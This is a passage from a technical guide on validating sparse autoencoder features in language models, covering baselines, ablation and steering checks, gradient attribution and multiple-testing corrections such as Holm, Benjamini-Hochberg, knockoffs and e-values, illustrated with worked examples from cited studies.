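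A feature can also pass a test on new texts because it tracks something that usually occurs with the concept. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with four known properties (voice, tense, sentiment and subject area) and varied how strongly pairs of them were correlated. Once the correlation in the training sentences passed 0.5, most methods, including probes trained on the correct labels, became worse at separating the two properties. The test texts should therefore include examples of the concept without the properties that usually occur with it, such as negative sentences about science if most of the science sentences are positive.

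### True features that an SAE misses

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the directions that produced them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues showed this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), using artificial data for which they knew the true directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE with settings that matched the data, 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time. For each true direction, they looked for the SAE feature with the highest cosine similarity.

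In the more realistic version, some true features were thousands of times more common than others. The reconstructions from all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance in the data. Yet three SAEs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. In the distribution Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activations, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data while missing nearly every rare feature.

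When all the true features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, although its explained variance was about 0.67. The artificial features were independent, unlike concepts in real text, so these percentages don't carry over to language models. But the experiment is strong evidence that good reconstruction doesn't imply good recovery. This matters for across-concept tests because a list of several thousand concepts will contain many rare ones, which are the most likely to have no proper feature.

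### Partly random SAEs

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues needed another comparison there. They trained ordinary SAEs alongside three kinds that could learn only in part:

- With a frozen decoder, the feature directions are random and stay fixed, while the encoder learns when each feature should be active.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
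- With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine each feature's response are random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

Most of the experiments used Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. To score interpretability, one language model described a feature from the passages that activated it most, and another used the description to predict which of 100 passages activated the feature. The probing score is the accuracy of a probe that uses one feature. For causal editing, the researchers trained a mask that selects which features to copy from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language people speak in Paris.

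| Measure | Trained SAE | Best partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The probing result arises because, among tens of thousands of random directions, a few will happen to overlap with the direction of almost any concept. The overlap is real, so it persists on new texts, and held-out data cannot show that it arose by chance. A one-feature probe with an accuracy of 0.69 is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has learned a feature for the concept. The editing result is less informative about single features, because the mask can combine any number of them.

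However, the table takes the best partly random SAE for each measure separately, and no single one did well on every measure. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.66 on probing and 0.73 on editing. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons per measure across two models, three layers and two SAE types, with three training runs each. Trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. Three runs are too few to treat the remaining comparisons as ties.

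These baselines are still partly trained. A frozen decoder has a fully trained encoder. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction learned in training, which is very high in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Part of the soft-frozen SAE's success may therefore come from learning. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the possible similarity to a learned direction from 0.6 to about 0.3, editing fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and probing from 0.66 to 0.64. Learned directions therefore seem to account for some, but not most, of the performance on these measures.

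Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training all three baselines on the same data as the SAE and reporting the gap between the SAE and each baseline on every measure. For a study of concepts, this means running the whole matching procedure on the partly random SAEs too. If a coalition reaches an F₁ of 0.81 in the trained SAE and 0.79 in a partly random one, the score mostly reflects the size of the dictionary and the freedom to choose features from it.

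### SAEs trained on random models

A randomized copy of the language model can also serve as the baseline. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on copies of these models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The copies kept nothing the originals had learned about language, except in one version that kept the original word vectors. For 100 features per SAE, a language model wrote an explanation of each feature and then judged whether marked tokens in a passage were the ones that activated it.

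The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped. They differed more for the smallest model, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in one-layer models. The scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, so that nothing in the model's input showed that two occurrences were the same word.

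That last result suggests why random models score so well. A random network still gives the same word similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a feature for "the" or "Paris", which is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens contributed to each feature's strongest activations. In random models, most features depended on one or a few tokens. In trained models, activations were spread over more tokens, and the spread grew in later layers. The trained models therefore seem to have more abstract features, although the interpretability score doesn't reflect the difference.

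Heap and colleagues review research on chess models, in which SAEs also found much more meaningful structure in models trained on chess games than in random ones. They point out that a useful chess concept, unlike many concepts in language, need not be rare or correspond to a single token. A concept that many different words can express, such as sarcasm, is therefore a better test of a feature than one with its own name, such as Paris.

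### Ablation

To ablate feature *i*, a researcher subtracts its contribution from the activation vector and lets the model continue from there:

x′ = x − fᵢdᵢ

If the model uses a feature for a concept, ablating the feature should worsen the model's predictions about that concept more than its other predictions. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests this on two layers in each of two Pythia models, which have 160 million and 410 million parameters. The researchers divided 1,200 passages of Wikipedia text into three sets that shared no articles. They trained the SAEs on 60% of the passages, assigned concepts to features on 20%, and ran the ablations on the remaining 20%. Because of this split, a coincidence in the articles used to assign concepts could not also help a feature pass the ablation test.

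A "concept" here is a single next token. The researchers assigned each feature the token with the highest enrichment:

enrichment = (share of the feature's active positions where the token comes next) / (share of all positions where it comes next)

They required an enrichment above 4 and took the 150 most enriched features from each layer, 600 in total. To check the threshold, they tested 16 features that should carry no concept, such as random directions and scrambled copies of real features. All 16 fell below the threshold, but they were easy to reject because none scored above 1.2.

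For each of the 600 features, the researchers measured how much ablation raised the prediction loss where the concept token came next (ΔL_C) and everywhere else (ΔL_other). They then divided the difference by its standard error:

S = (ΔL_C − ΔL_other) / standard error

A feature counted as supported if S was above 1.96 and ΔL_C was positive. For example, if ablating a feature raises the loss by 0.30 on the concept and 0.05 elsewhere, and the difference has a standard error of 0.10, then S is 2.5 and the feature is supported.

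Removing any active feature may disturb the model, so the researchers also ablated up to three matched controls for each feature and measured the effect on the original feature's concept. The controls were features from the same layer that were active about as often and as strongly but had a different top concept. In the 405 cases that allowed a comparison, ablation supported 45% of the enriched features and 0.5% of the controls. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 29 to 58 percentage points and accounts for several features sharing one concept. Across the four layers, the share of supported features ranged from 24% to 58%.

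Enrichment is therefore good evidence of a specific effect, since the controls almost never had one. But more than half of the strongly enriched features failed the test, and a stricter choice would not have helped much, because only 55% of the ten most enriched features per layer passed.

### What the ablation test can miss

A feature can fail the ablation test and still have an effect, because the standard error is large when a concept is rare. In the example above, a standard error of 0.15 would lower S to only 1.7, and the feature would fail even though its effect was unchanged. The researchers left out 191 features because their tokens appeared fewer than 30 times in the last set of passages. Of these, 118 had the same concept, the fragment "send" in "Townsend", a name from a single article. If all 191 count as failures, the supported share falls from 0.45 to 0.31.

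The dictionary may also have split a concept among several features, so that the others compensate when a researcher removes one. Ablating all of these features together would then be a fairer test.

To measure the test's sensitivity, the researchers also ablated directions that should matter. For each concept token, they used the direction in activation space along which the model's score for that token changes fastest. In the smaller model, the test detected 79% of these directions at one layer and all of them at the other. In the larger model, it detected 55% at one layer and 7% at the other. At the layer with 7%, ablating the direction usually harmed other predictions more than predictions of the concept, so the result there does not measure the test's sensitivity.

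In the smaller model alone, ablation supported 40% of the enriched features and none of the controls, and the test detected 90% of the known directions. If the enriched features' real effects were as strong as those of the known directions, missed effects would account for few of the 60% that ablation did not support. But their effects may well be weaker, and the test would then miss more of them.

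The researchers also changed the procedure after seeing the results of a first run, in which ablation supported 0.46 of the features and 0.07 of the controls. They introduced the three-way split, defined a concept as the next token, and used several controls per feature. The two runs agree on the main finding, but the very low figure for the controls in the second run depends partly on these changes.

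### Steering

Ablation can only test a feature where it is already active. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations, including on texts where the feature is inactive. In the Pythia experiment, 65% of the 405 features passed the steering test, including 100 of the 222 that had failed the ablation test, and 70% passed at least one of the two. The researchers had not planned steering as their main measure and ran no matched controls for it, so some features may have passed only because adding any vector of that size would have helped.

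A feature that promotes its concept may also change other things. In the sentences with four known properties, Mueller and colleagues found that most features tracked only one property, though each property was spread over many features. A probe needed at least ten features before adding more brought little improvement. The SAEs had separated the properties well by the usual correlational measures, but steering a single feature generally changed several properties, even when the SAE's training sentences contained every combination of properties equally often. A feature that responds only to sentiment may therefore also shift the tense or the subject when a researcher adds it.

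Any study that changes one feature per concept and treats the result as the effect of that concept needs to check whether the change also affects other concepts. Researchers can measure several unrelated concepts in the same output and report how much each one changes. They should also report the steering strength, because a very large push can produce activation vectors that no natural text would produce.

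### Why association need not predict an effect

In an example from *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A statistical screen had selected 39 features for this kind of question. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the activations much less. The researchers picked the example afterwards to illustrate that a feature's rank can be a poor guide to its effect, but there is also a general argument for this.

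Suppose two numbers inside a model, a and b, are equal on every natural text, and the output depends only on b. A probe on a predicts the output perfectly. If a researcher changes a and leaves b alone, nothing happens. No amount of natural text can reveal this, because a and b never differ there. The general argument has four steps:

1. A researcher records the model's activations and outputs on a set of prompts. With *n* prompts, the differences between the activation vectors cover at most *n* − 1 independent directions.
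2. Take a direction z that is perpendicular to all of these differences, and let F(x) be the model's output for activation vector x. Now imagine a second model with output G(x) = F(x) + z · (x − x₀), where x₀ is one of the recorded vectors.
3. For every recorded vector, the added term is zero. F and G therefore produce the same data, and with them the same correlations, mean differences, p-values and probe weights.
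4. Suppose the researcher steers by adding a vector u that lies partly along z. The effect under G differs from the effect under F by z · u. A longer z makes this difference as large as we like, and reversing z changes its sign.

The recorded data are therefore compatible with a positive or negative effect of any size. In the study's groups of at most eleven prompts, nearly all of a typical steering vector lay outside the directions that the prompts covered. More prompts would cover more directions, but they can't separate quantities that always vary together in natural text. The argument also assumes that the researcher knows only how the model behaves on the prompts. A researcher who has the model's weights can do better, because the weights determine how the output responds to any small change.

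The study calls this response the intervention attribution. If Δ is the change to the activations on a given prompt and ∇F is the gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to each activation, then:

attribution = average over prompts of Δ · ∇F

Computing the attribution takes one backward pass through the model per prompt. The study also proves that a linear probe's prediction differs from the attribution for three reasons. First, the output may depend nonlinearly on the activations, so a line fitted across prompts has the wrong slope. Second, the probe's estimate for the feature may include the effects of other activations that usually vary with the feature but that the intervention leaves unchanged. Third, an ablation may change the feature most on the prompts where the model is most or least sensitive to that change.

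In GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, the attribution for a typical selected feature was only 3% to 5% of the probe's slope. For single-feature ablations that had any effect, gradients predicted the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases and probes in 17% to 35%. Probes can score below chance here because the study counted a prediction of zero as wrong. They often predicted zero because they read only the last token, where many features are never active. The gradients' average error in predicting the size of the effects was also smaller than the probes' in all four models, by 0.11 to 0.30 standard deviations of the answer's log-probability within a task.

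A gradient describes small changes, so it becomes less reliable as the intervention grows. When the researchers steered by an amount matched to a feature's highest observed activation, the gradient-based attribution still had the right sign for nearly all features. At five times that amount, it was off by more than half its own size for most of them. Gradients are therefore a quick way to choose features for an intervention, but a researcher reporting an effect should run the intervention at the intended strength.

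### What each check supports

| Check | What a pass supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on new texts | The feature's activity predicts the concept in texts like these | Whether it tracks the concept or something that accompanies it |
| Better score than partly random SAEs | Training the SAE improved the match | Whether the model uses the feature |
| Ablation with matched controls | The model's predictions about the concept depend on the feature in these texts | Which other features also contribute |
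| Steering, with other concepts measured | Adding the feature changes the concept selectively, at the strength tested | Whether the feature does the same in natural text |

The checks a study needs depend on its claim. If the claim is only about when features are active, such as whether abstract concepts activate more features than concrete ones, the first two checks are enough. If the claim is about effects on the output, the researcher has to intervene on the feature of every concept in the sample, because successful ablations for twenty concepts don't establish an effect for the other several thousand.

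Dropping every concept whose feature fails the ablation test can distort a test across concepts. If the question is whether abstract concepts have weaker effects than concrete ones, dropping the failures removes the weakest effects from both groups and can hide a real difference. It is safer to choose concepts using their features' activation on new texts and the comparison with partly random SAEs, and then keep every measured effect, including those near zero.

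## Screening thousands of features for one concept

A feature screen runs one test per feature. The SAE for GPT-2 small has 24,576 features, so about 1,229 (0.05 × 24,576) would pass at the 0.05 threshold even if none tracked the concept. If 1,500 pass, about four in five are false positives, but some of the rest probably do track the concept, because independent tests would almost never produce that many passes by chance.

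The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here it becomes 0.05 / 24,576, or about 2 in a million. The probability of at least one false positive in the whole screen is then at most 5%.

### Three corrections on one list

The table applies three corrections to an invented screen of ten features, sorted by p-value.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
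|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.0060 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.0210 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.0240 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.0410 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.1800 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.3500 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.6200 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.9000 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |
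| Features selected | 6 without correction | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Bonferroni compares every p-value with 0.05 / 10 and keeps one feature.

Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 10, the next with 0.05 / 9, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. Here it stops at the fourth feature and keeps three. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's method. If *m* of the features are unrelated to the concept, then when Holm's method reaches the first of them, at least *m* features are still on the list, so the limit is at most 0.05 / *m*. The probability that any of those *m* p-values is that small is at most 5%.

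The Benjamini-Hochberg method (BH) compares the *k*-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × *k* / 10, finds the largest *k* that passes, and keeps all features up to that rank. The fifth feature is the last to pass, so BH keeps five, including the fourth, whose p-value is above its own limit of 0.02. Ten unrelated features would produce about 0.25 p-values below 0.025 on average. Five features fall below 0.025, so about 0.25 / 5, or 5%, of them should be false positives.

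Bonferroni and Holm control the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive in the screen. BH controls the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false findings among all findings. Holm is never less powerful than Bonferroni, so simplicity is almost the only reason to prefer Bonferroni. Family-wise control makes sense when a researcher will interpret each feature individually and a single mistake would be serious. BH is better when the screen only supplies candidates for a later check, such as ablation. However, its 5% applies to the whole list. About ten of 200 findings should be false, and a researcher who writes about the ten with the most surprising labels may have picked mostly those.

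Bonferroni and Holm are valid however the features depend on one another. The proof that BH is valid requires independent p-values or a particular kind of positive dependence. Carlson (2025) argues in *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data* that SAE features depend on each other in ways too complicated to assume either. The Benjamini-Yekutieli method allows for any dependence by dividing the BH limits by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. That sum is 2.9 for ten features and 10.7 for 24,576. Under this method, only the first feature on the list above would remain significant.

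Dependence between features also makes false findings occur in groups. If 50 features respond to the same few texts, a chance imbalance in those texts can make all 50 significant at once. At an FDR of 5%, many screens may then have no false findings while a few have dozens.

### The GPT-2 small audit

The study by Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, which compared 61 failures with 239 successes on 300 prompts, is a complete screen of this kind. For each feature they computed Welch's t:

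t = (average on failures − average on successes) / √(s₁²/61 + s₂²/239)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations in the two groups. Welch's test doesn't assume that the groups have the same spread, so it suits a feature that barely activates in one of them. The researchers chose Holm over BH because they planned to check every significant feature against its label by hand.

Of the 24,576 features, 146 passed, and 105 had Cohen's *d* beyond 0.8. About 96% had a *d* between −0.2 and 0.2. With groups of this size, chance alone would put only about 84% of active features in that range, so many features were probably inactive on all 300 short prompts. Dropping inactive features before testing would have made the correction less strict, and it is valid because the decision doesn't use the labels.

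The 146 features are far from 146 separate findings. The ten strongest had *d* values between 2.66 and 2.93, and they seem to carry almost the same information. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi trained classifiers to predict failure and scored them by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Input to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Strongest feature | 0.839 |
| Ten strongest features | 0.837 |
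| 100 strongest features | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 features | 0.933 |
| The 768 original activations | 0.929 |

The nine features after the first added nothing. The original activations did as well as the best 100 features, so the SAE made the signal easier to name but did not improve prediction.

The phrase "the keys" accounts for most of the result. When the researchers removed the 45 prompts containing those words, only five features passed and the largest *d* fell to about 1.4. Part of this drop comes from a loss of statistical power, because only 19 failures remained and the audit's cautious formula then required a t of nearly 7 to pass, up from about 5.3. The audit therefore can't show that the other 141 features were all detecting keys, though the size of the drop makes it likely that many were.

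They also generated new prompts with other random seeds. Over five runs, including the original, the model failed on 75% to 93% of the prompts with "the keys". Feature 17,491 ranked first only in the original run, and three other features took first place in the other four. The screen reliably showed that something about these prompts was associated with failure, but which feature ranked first was largely luck.

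### One text, one observation

Each row in the audit represented one prompt, although the SAE produces activations for every token. Using tokens as rows would have multiplied the sample size without adding independent evidence, because tokens in one text share its topic, style and author.

An invented screen uses 100 film reviews, 50 favourable and 50 unfavourable, each 200 tokens long. One feature is active on every token of any review in Spanish, and five of the favourable reviews and two of the unfavourable ones are in Spanish. If the test counts tokens, the feature is active on 1,000 of 10,000 favourable tokens and 400 of 10,000 unfavourable ones, which gives a p-value below 10⁻⁶⁰. If the test counts reviews, the feature is active in five of 50 favourable reviews and two of 50 unfavourable ones, and the p-value is 0.44. Correcting for the number of features would not fix the mistake of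 counting tokens instead of reviews, because the wrong p-value is small enough to pass any such correction.

*Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) reports a screen of 16,384 features in a protein model that sensibly uses the sequence as its unit. For each feature, the researchers counted the sequences in which it was active, regardless of how many positions it covered in each. They applied BH at an FDR of 0.001, then kept only features with a log odds ratio above 1 (an effect-size filter) and activity in at least 5% of the sequences with the property of interest. They also discarded features that mostly peaked at the edges of the extracted regions, because the extraction had probably caused those peaks.

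The minimum share of 5% is useful because ratios favour rare features. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* explains why this happens with enrichment, which is a token's frequency where the feature is active divided by its frequency overall. If a feature is active only on the token and catches every occurrence, its score equals the total number of positions divided by the number where the feature is active, so the rarest such feature ranks first, however little evidence there is for it. Ranking features by how often they are active favours common ones instead. In the same study, it returned features whose top token was "the".

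Even a single text can be too small a unit of analysis. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, draws 50 answers from a model for each of eight questions and treats the question as the unit, since answers to the same question resemble each other. The 300 prompts in the GPT-2 small audit were also related, because they came from four templates and eight objects. Anyone screening features with templated prompts should at least check whether the findings hold within each template and each object.

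Nadaf also points out a limit of permutation tests, which get a p-value by shuffling the labels and recomputing the statistic. With 10,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 1 in 10,000. A researcher would need about half a million shuffles per feature to reach the Bonferroni threshold for 24,576 features.

### Knockoffs

Corrected p-values don't show whether a feature adds anything to the features that accompany it. Knockoffs, a method from general statistics, are designed for that question. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied them to an SAE with 32,768 features for Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Estimating the correlations among all the features would have taken far more sentences, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 with the highest average activation. The procedure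 then has four steps:

1. For each feature, the researcher generates an artificial copy, its knockoff, without using the sentiment labels. Swapping any feature with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all 1,024 variables unchanged.
2. A single classifier predicts sentiment from the 512 features and 512 knockoffs together. A penalty pushes unhelpful weights to zero.
3. Each feature gets a score W, the size of its own weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
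4. The researcher selects all features with W of at least *t*, where *t* is the smallest value that satisfies

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

Under the null hypothesis, a feature adds no information about sentiment once the other 511 are known. The feature and its knockoff are then interchangeable, so its score W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many strongly positive scores are due to chance. With a target FDR of q = 0.1, Enkhbayar's threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored below −0.158.

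The guarantee holds for features that depend on one another in any way, but only if the knockoffs match their distribution. Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a normal distribution with estimated correlations, but SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. One of the selected features was active on only 5% of the sentences, while a knockoff from a normal distribution is almost never exactly zero. The feature and its knockoff are therefore not interchangeable, and the FDR may differ from 0.1 in either direction. Enkhbayar mentions the normal approximation in the abstract but claims in the introduction that FDR control holds "regardless of the underlying distribution", which is too strong.

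Enkhbayar also concludes that 75% of the examined features "represent noise or spurious correlations". That doesn't follow, because a feature can also miss the threshold when there is too little data or when a near-duplicate carries the same information, as often happens with split features. The scores suggest that the selection missed some related features. Of the 512 scores, 332 were positive. If unrelated features score positive about as often as negative, at most 180 of the positive scores are due to chance, which leaves roughly 150 features with some signal. The 25% that passed is also a poor estimate for the other 32,256 features, because Enkhbayar chose the 512 for being active, and seven of the ten highest-scoring features were active on more than half the sentences.

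As further support, the paper reports that the selected features' scores were 5.4 times as large as the others' on average, with a Cohen's *d* of 1.79. But the groups come from splitting the scores at a threshold, so a large gap was inevitable. If we draw random numbers from a normal distribution and separate the top quarter from the rest, the ratio is about 2 and *d* is about 2.5. The lopsided range of the scores, from −0.45 to 1.55, is better evidence of real signal.

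Enkhbayar acknowledges that a selected feature may still have no effect on the model's output. The method conditions on the other 511 features, but not on the rest of the dictionary or on anything else about the sentences. The method would probably have selected a "keys" feature in GPT-2 small as readily as Holm's procedure did.

### E-values and e-BH

An e-value is a nonnegative number that measures evidence against a null hypothesis, with larger values being stronger evidence. If the hypothesis is true, the e-value averages at most 1, so the probability that it is 20 or more is at most 1 in 20. An e-value of 20 is therefore enough to reject the hypothesis at the 0.05 level.

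One way to build an e-value is to bet against the null hypothesis. Suppose a researcher ablates a feature on one text after another and records whether the model's loss rises. Under the null hypothesis, a rise and a fall are equally likely. The researcher starts with 1 and multiplies by 1.5 after each rise and by 0.5 after each fall, which leaves the expected amount unchanged under the null. After 16 rises and 4 falls, the e-value is 1.5¹⁶ × 0.5⁴, or about 41. This corresponds to a p-value of 1/41, or about 0.024, which is weaker evidence than the p-value of 0.006 from a standard one-sided test of the same data.

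In exchange, the researcher can check the running total after every text and stop once it is high enough. Stopping this way with an ordinary p-value would increase the risk of a false positive. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) lists this freedom to stop early as one of two advantages of e-values. The other is that multiplying independent e-values gives another valid e-value.

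The e-BH procedure applies e-values to a screen. With *m* features and a target FDR of α, it sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th is at least m / (kα). It then selects the top *k*. The proof that this works takes three steps:

1. If the procedure selects R features, each of them has an e-value of at least m / (Rα). So 1/R is at most α/m times that e-value.
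2. The share of false findings is the sum of 1/R over the selected features whose null hypothesis is true. By step 1, it is at most α/m times the sum of their e-values.
3. Each of those e-values averages at most 1, and there are at most *m* of them. The expected share of false findings is therefore at most α.

The proof does not assume independence, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the quantities depend on one another. According to the textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), the only admissible methods for combining dependent tests are based on e-values, so for any other valid method, some e-value method does at least as well. *A generalized e-value feature detection method with FDR control at multiple resolutions* (2024) describes a way to convert the output of existing selection procedures into e-values, for single features or for groups.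 Testing groups could help when a dictionary has split a concept among several features.

Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* applies e-BH to e-values from paired ablations on GPT-2 small, using the same task of completing a sentence with the recipient's name. At α = 0.05, e-BH selected six of 89 candidate features, and published interpretations of five of them fit the task. By the formula above, each selected feature must have had an e-value of at least 89 / (6 × 0.05), or about 297.

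Knockoffs based on a normal distribution selected none of the 89. This is weaker evidence against knockoffs than it seems, because their formula has a 1 in its numerator. At a target of 0.05, they can only select at least 20 features or none. If only six features mattered and the knockoffs used the same target, they were bound to fail. The two methods also test different hypotheses, since Khera's e-values measure the effect of removing a feature and knockoffs measure association.

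### Using a screen to study texts

Social scientists have begun to use feature screens to find how two groups of texts differ when they don't know in advance what to look for. *Position* (2025) argues that SAEs work best for this, because other methods can detect known concepts but are poor at listing unknown ones.

Carlson's method records whether each feature was active on any token of each text. It then controls the probability of *k* or more false findings, which is the family-wise error rate when *k* = 1. The researcher chooses *k*, which must be small for the theory to hold. To set the threshold, Carlson uses a bootstrap with 10,000 rounds. Each round gives every text a random weight and recomputes the statistics for all features together, which preserves the dependence between them. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the *k*-th largest statistic across rounds.

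Carlson applied this to an experiment with 1,033 participants. Each saw one of two tweets, which differed in whether the author had read a supporting article before or after joining a campaign against defunding the police, and explained in their own words why they thought the author had joined. Carlson tested 12,005 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. With *k* = 1, two features passed, both for mentions of articles, and each differed by about 13 percentage points between the groups. Plain Bonferroni would have selected the same two. With *k* = 5, 11 passed, including features for prestigious authors and for words such as "might". Up to four of the 11 could be false without violating the guarantee. Most concern articles or police funding, so the 11 amount to perhaps four or five distinct findings. Longer answers also have more chances to activate any feature, so it helps to check whether one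 group wrote more.

In a second application, to 503 answers about the causes of inflation, the same method returned 818 findings out of 3,915 features. Here the null hypothesis was that a feature is never active in the population. A single activation refutes that, so the count of 818 has little meaning. The confidence intervals are more useful. A feature for political commentary was active in 84% to 94% of answers, and one for monetary policy in 22% to 36%.

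A feature's label can be wrong even when the statistical test on that feature is correct. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents HypotheSAEs, a method that addresses this by testing the label itself. It trains an SAE on numerical representations of the texts and uses a penalised regression to select the features that best predict an outcome, such as clicks on a headline. A language model then describes each selected feature in words. Another language model marks which new texts fit the description, and the researchers test whether those marks predict the outcome.

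Movva and colleagues prove that this works if the description is accurate. For an outcome between 0 and 1, let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts where the feature is active and texts where it isn't. The same difference for the description lies within δ of S, where

δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the two shares of texts without the feature and without the described concept)

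Suppose S is 0.30, precision and recall are at least 0.9, and the feature and the described concept are each absent from 95% of texts. Then δ is about 0.11, so the description must separate the outcomes by at least 0.30 − 0.11 = 0.19. If precision and recall were 0.7, δ would be 0.32, which is larger than S, and the theorem would not guarantee any separation. In tests on headlines, restaurant reviews and US congressional speeches, 45 of 60 descriptions significantly predicted the outcome in new texts, compared with at most 24 for each of three other methods.

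A description can still predict an outcome because it is correlated with another variable. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method to account for known variables in the selection step. In the GPT-2 small audit, including the object as one of these variables would have removed most of the signal from feature 17,491.

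### Why the winning feature looks too good

Correcting for multiple tests limits false findings, but it doesn't make the reported effect sizes accurate. In a comparison of 61 failures with 239 successes, the *d* of a feature unrelated to the outcome has a standard deviation of about 0.14. Among 24,576 independent features like this, the largest *d* would be about 0.6, which is usually considered a medium effect, but that feature's expected *d* on new prompts would be zero.

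Screening also overestimates real effects. With these groups, a feature needs an estimated *d* of about 0.75 to pass the Bonferroni threshold. If its true *d* is 0.5, it passes only when chance inflates the estimate by at least half, which happens about 4% of the time. Any such feature on the list of significant features therefore has an inflated estimate. The bias is severe for features just above the threshold and small for those far above it, such as feature 17,491.

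The same bias affects anything else computed on the data used to select the features. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the features once, using all 300 prompts, and then cross-validated classifiers on the top 100. They therefore tested each classifier on prompts they had already used to choose its features, so the AUC of 0.927 is probably a little too high. The original activations needed no such selection, so a fair comparison would favour them slightly more.

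The usual solution, as with precision and recall, is to select features on one part of the texts and estimate their effects on the rest. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* used 7,063 prompts to choose features, applying BH within each task, and estimated every reported effect on 1,755 others. A split also makes the correction for multiple tests milder. If a researcher carries 20 features forward, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05 / 20, or 0.0025. With half the audit's prompts, a *d* of about 0.67 would then pass, compared with 0.75 in the full screen. However, selection uses fewer texts, so it may miss weaker features.

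Carlson reports confidence intervals for all the features, wide enough that fewer than *k* of them miss their true values in 95% of samples. This avoids splitting the data, so every text can be used for the screen, which matters when there are only 500 or 1,000, but each feature's interval is wider than it would be after a split.

Testing on a held-out part of the prompts corrects only for selection. If prompts with "the keys" appear in both parts, feature 17,491 will pass again with almost the same effect size. Putting all prompts with the same object in the same part is a harder test, because a feature that responds to only one object then has nothing to respond to in the other part.

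## Testing one relation across thousands of concepts

The test on abstract and concrete concepts can give an extremely small p-value even when the correlation is close to zero. Suppose a researcher steers each of the 16,384 features in a dictionary by the same amount, and each feature stands for a different concept. The correlation between the concepts' abstractness ratings and the measured effects on output is r = 0.05, so more abstract concepts tend to have very slightly larger effects.

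### How the number of features drives the p-value

The standard test converts the correlation into a t-value:

t = r√((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

Here n is the number of features. The null hypothesis is that the true correlation is zero, and the formula treats the features as independent. With r = 0.05 and n = 16,384, the square root is about 128, so t ≈ 6.4 and p ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 7 billion.

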